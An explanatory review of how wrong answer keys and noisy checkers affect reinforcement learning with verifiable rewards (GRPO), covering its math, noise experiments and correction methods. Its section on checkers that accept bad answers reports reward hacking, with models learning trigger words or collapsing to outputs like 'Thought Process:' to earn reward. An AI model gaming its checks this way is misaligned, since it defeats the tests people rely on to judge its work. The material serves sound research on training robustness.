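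Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats three steps. The model writes several answers to a question, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differ. A program called the checker compares each final answer with the key, or runs generated code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the answers that passed more probable and the others less probable.

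The usual rule for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the model writes G answers y₁ to y_G to a question x, and they earn the rewards r₁ to r_G. Write r̄ for the average reward, s for the standard deviation of the rewards and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y. Then

change in parameters = learning rate × (1/G) Σᵢ [(rᵢ − r̄)/s] ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

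Each term raises or lowers the probability of one answer, depending on the sign of the bracket. If two of eight answers match the key, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each matching answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Most implementations also use clipping, which limits how much one round of training can change an answer's probability. Many add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

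### Reward training discounts large errors

Suppose only one answer matches the key and the model writes it with probability p. The expected reward is p, and the slope of p with respect to that answer's logit is p(1 − p), as for any softmax probability. Following the samples gives the same result. With probability p the model writes the matching answer, whose reward is 1 − p above the average, and this pushes its logit up by (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p it writes something else, whose reward is p below the average, and this pushes the matching logit up by p². The average push is

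p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

In terms of the prediction error e = 1 − p, the update function is U(e) = e(1 − e), the same as for absolute error. Absolute error is one minus the expected reward, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing expected reward. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this connection for image classification, where rewarding a classifier for accuracy gives the gradient of the right label's probability, without the logarithm that makes cross-entropy's update monotone. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a formula for any set of rewards, in which the push on each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

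GRPO also divides by the standard deviation s, which is about √(p(1 − p)) for a large group. The push becomes √(e(1 − e)), which is flatter but still falls to zero at e = 0 and e = 1.

| Error e | Cross-entropy | Expected reward | GRPO, large group | Chance that none of 16 answers matches the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.002% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 19% |
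| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 85% |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 98% |

When no answer in the group matches the answer key, every reward is 0 and equals the average, so the question produces no update. Cross-entropy would produce its largest update in this case.

Some wrong keys do little harm because the model never gives the answer they reward. Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 correctly with 408 60% of the time and makes a common slip, 398, 30% of the time. If the key is 7,153 because someone copied it from another question, the model never matches it, and only the time spent on the question is wasted. If the key is 398, the push towards the wrong answer is the probability of giving it times the probability of not giving it, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is close to the maximum of 0.25.

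It also prevents the model from learning from a correct key when none of its sampled answers match that key. If the model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, only about one in 6,000 groups of 16 answers contains a solution, and the model learns nothing from the key in the others. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a model of GRPO in which an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays there. Training on other questions can still make that answer reachable, because all questions share the same parameters.

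### Active and inactive wrong keys

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key inactive if the model never produces it and active if it sometimes does. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 800 mathematics questions and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the keys. For inactive noise, they replaced the key with a string the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced it during training with a wrong answer the model had produced.

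The table gives the average score in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, with plain GRPO and with the relabelling method described below. The starting model scored 24.8%.

| Wrong keys | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with relabelling | Active: GRPO | Active: with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
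| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 90% inactive keys, the 80 remaining correct keys still raised the score by 11 points, but with 90% active keys, the model's final score was lower than its starting score. At intermediate noise levels, the two kinds of noise had about the same effect on mathematics scores, but active noise hurt other scores more. At 50%, the average on three tests of science and general reasoning was 57.2% with inactive noise and 49.1% with active noise.

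Raising the share of inactive keys from 10% to 30% lowered the score by almost six points, probably because it left fewer usable questions in a set of only 800. When Yang and colleagues trained on 4,000 questions with half the keys inactive, plain GRPO reached 40.5% instead of 36.1%.

Their relabelling method, online label refinement, relies on the same early phase of learning as methods for image classifiers. In a run with half the keys wrong, the model's most common answer became correct about equally fast on questions with right and wrong keys, and only later did the questions with wrong keys fall behind. The method therefore trains on the supplied keys for a few passes, five in the best setting, and records each question's most common answer and its share of the group. It then replaces the key with that answer if two conditions hold:

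- The share has been rising from pass to pass.
- The current most common answer is also the most common one over all passes so far.

Under 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers that met both conditions were right, and dropping either condition lowered this share by about 20 percentage points. The method can still replace a right key with a wrong answer if the model is growing more confident in that answer. The accompanying theorem rules this out by assuming that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong key, and that progress on questions with right keys carries over to questions with wrong keys.

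The small-loss method lowered the mathematics score under 50% active noise from 35.5% to 18.1%. Yang and colleagues explain that a small loss in RLVR often means that all the answers in a group got the same reward, so the method keeps the questions from which the model learns least.

### Do models improve on wholly wrong keys?

The best-known evidence that RLVR tolerates bad keys comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 24.1 percentage points with keys that were all meant to be wrong and by 21.4 points with random rewards. The paper's 2026 version gives a rise of 29.1 points for correct keys.

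Random rewards say nothing about the answers, so their pushes cancel on average and the gain must have another source. Researchers have proposed several:

- Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which they argue favours habits that the model already had from its earlier training.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces this route inside the network and finds layers that switch it from reasoning to recall.
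- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts, because the bias from clipping is too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) leave the question open in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies. They also note that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from spurious rewards or got worse, and that the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition too recent for it to have seen. The gains are therefore poor evidence that models can learn new mathematics from wrong keys.

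In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and the software sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. After a fuller check, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 questions whose keys were wrong.

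Zhu and Kang retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these questions. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on the easier AMC problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box, as instructed. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

These keys were almost guaranteed to be active because they came from the model's own mistakes. During training the model received rewards 149% higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to write the answers that the keys marked as correct. Its answers also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

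Keys drawn at random from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000 did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. A likely explanation is that accidental matches, though rare, were nearly the only source of reward. GRPO's division by s magnifies rare matches. If one answer in a group of 16 matches, the push on it is 0.24, compared with 0.06 without the division. Guessing a plausible whole number may then have earned more reward than working out the answer. Yang and colleagues' inactive keys avoided this because they were strings that the model would hardly ever write.

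The damage in Zhu and Kang's experiments grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over the benchmarks, so "destructive" is a strong word for the lower rates. But the share can be high in real datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 of the queries (62%) were wrong. Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower in accuracy when trained on the original queries than when trained on the corrected ones.

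They also tested five modifications of GRPO with half the keys wrong. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. Unlike the relabelling method of Yang and colleagues, none of the five changes the keys.

### When the checker makes random mistakes

Other studies that find RLVR robust use a different kind of error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a random share of the questions, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on MATH-500 and reached 75.9% with no rewards reversed and 72.0% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. With rewards reversed on 50%, it learned nothing.

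Rad and colleagues explain this threshold with a single number. Let J be the chance that the checker rewards a right answer minus the chance that it rewards a wrong one. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the expected reward is

(chance of rewarding a wrong answer) + J × p

and its slope with respect to the logit of the right answer is J p(1 − p). Random mistakes therefore scale the push by J. A checker that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. When J is positive, p rises to 1. When J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and when J is negative, p falls to 0. Reversing a random half of the rewards gives J = 0.

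*Rate or Fate?* claims that noise changes only the speed of learning while J stays positive, and that training at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. That estimate is right for a question the model answers correctly half the time, but under GRPO the delay is much longer near the end of training. Division by s speeds up clean training when nearly all rewards agree, and random mistakes keep them from agreeing. At p = 0.99, with the checker wrong on a quarter of answers of each kind, progress is about nine times slower than with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues' formulas show the same effect. With a perfect checker, the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² after t steps, but it shrinks only as 1/t if the checker sometimes rejects right answers.

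In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, Qwen-2.5-3B learned to write Python code with rewards that had been flipped at chosen rates. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Training lasted for two passes through the data, so slower learning also meant a lower final score. The score also depended on the type of mistake. At J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems if most mistakes were rejections of right code and 14.6% if most were acceptances of wrong code, compared with 20.8% for a perfect checker.

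The analysis also applies to a single question with a fixed wrong key. The checker never rewards the right answer, so J is zero if the key is inactive and negative if it is active. If the key is active, training on that question alone always teaches the model the wrong answer. Yet Lv and colleagues' model learned from data in which 40% of questions had J = −1.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. They measured that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, more than 99% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from the gradients of the other questions. Errors that point in unrelated directions largely cancel when these gradients are added. Going from 16 to 256 questions multiplies the shared, correct part of the update by 16 and the scattered errors by only 4.

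Flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random shrank the update but left its direction unchanged. Flipping the same share by one rule for all questions, which marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, destroyed the direction. The rule favoured short answers on every question, so the errors added up instead of cancelling.

The same work studies training without an answer key, using the model's most common answer instead. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, that answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the whole batch's update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of those questions. This result applies to individual updates, and by the end of a full run, the model's most common answer was still more accurate when it had trained with true keys.

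### Correcting for a known error rate

If the checker's mistakes are random and their rates are known, a formula can remove the bias on average, as rDPO does for preference pairs. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapt a correction from classification with noisy labels. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a right one does not. The corrected reward is

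(observed reward − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where the denominator is J. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. Right answers then earn 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and wrong ones earn 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any such shift and rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation without noise.

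They argue, contrary to Rad and colleagues, that noise affects where training ends as well as its speed. The difference comes from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training stops where the push from the rewards balances the pull of the penalty, and noise weakens only the push. In their formula, with a starting accuracy of 0.3 and a penalty weight of 2, accuracy settles at 0.54 with a perfect checker and at 0.44 with one that is wrong 20% of the time.

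The next table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, after training with Dr. GRPO and artificially flipped rewards. With clean rewards, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% and Llama-3.2-1B 65.7%.

| ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J | Qwen: uncorrected | Qwen: corrected | Llama: uncorrected | Llama: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
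| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

Subtracting the group's mean removes ρ⁺, so in Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies every weight by 1/J. With one pair of rates for all questions, this is the same as raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/J and multiplying the penalty by J. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better penalty setting. That would also explain how the corrected Llama model could beat the one trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues attribute that result to a regularising effect.

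The method assumes that J is positive, that the error rates are known or well estimated, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. El Mansouri and colleagues used existing reward models in place of an answer key and estimated their error rates. One model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, and with it the correction raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. On a programming benchmark, the gains were 1.5 points and 0.1 points.

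A fixed wrong key violates the last assumption, because the checker makes the same mistake every time the model gives the same answer. Multiplying all weights by 1/J strengthens updates towards wrong keys as much as updates towards right ones. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction, which failed even when they supplied the true share of wrong keys.

### Checkers that accept bad answers

Some checkers have a flaw that works on every question, such as accepting any answer that contains a certain word. Each exploit then pushes the shared parameters in the same direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments with such flaws planted in a checker for simple reasoning tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, a checker that accepted any answer containing "python" cut the share of problems solved from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly",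 accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

The general formula for reward training explains these differences. The push towards a trigger is the probability that the model already uses it times the extra reward it earns, so a trigger that the model never writes has no effect, however badly the checker handles it. The push grows as the model uses the trigger more often, which is why a flaw that looks harmless at the start can later dominate the model's outputs. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker was a language model that approved text that merely opened like reasoning. After training, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

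Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the apparent contradictions come from comparing different kinds of error. Lv and colleagues studied random reversals, Zhu and Kang studied wrong keys that follow the model's own mistakes, and the collapses came from flaws the model could learn to exploit. The dispute between Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues is mostly about the training set-up. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed training budget, a penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping in a short test raised their uncorrected result by about 6 points.

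Differences between models remain unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although the theory predicts only slower learning at the resulting J of 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence that random errors are mostly harmless may not carry over to other models.
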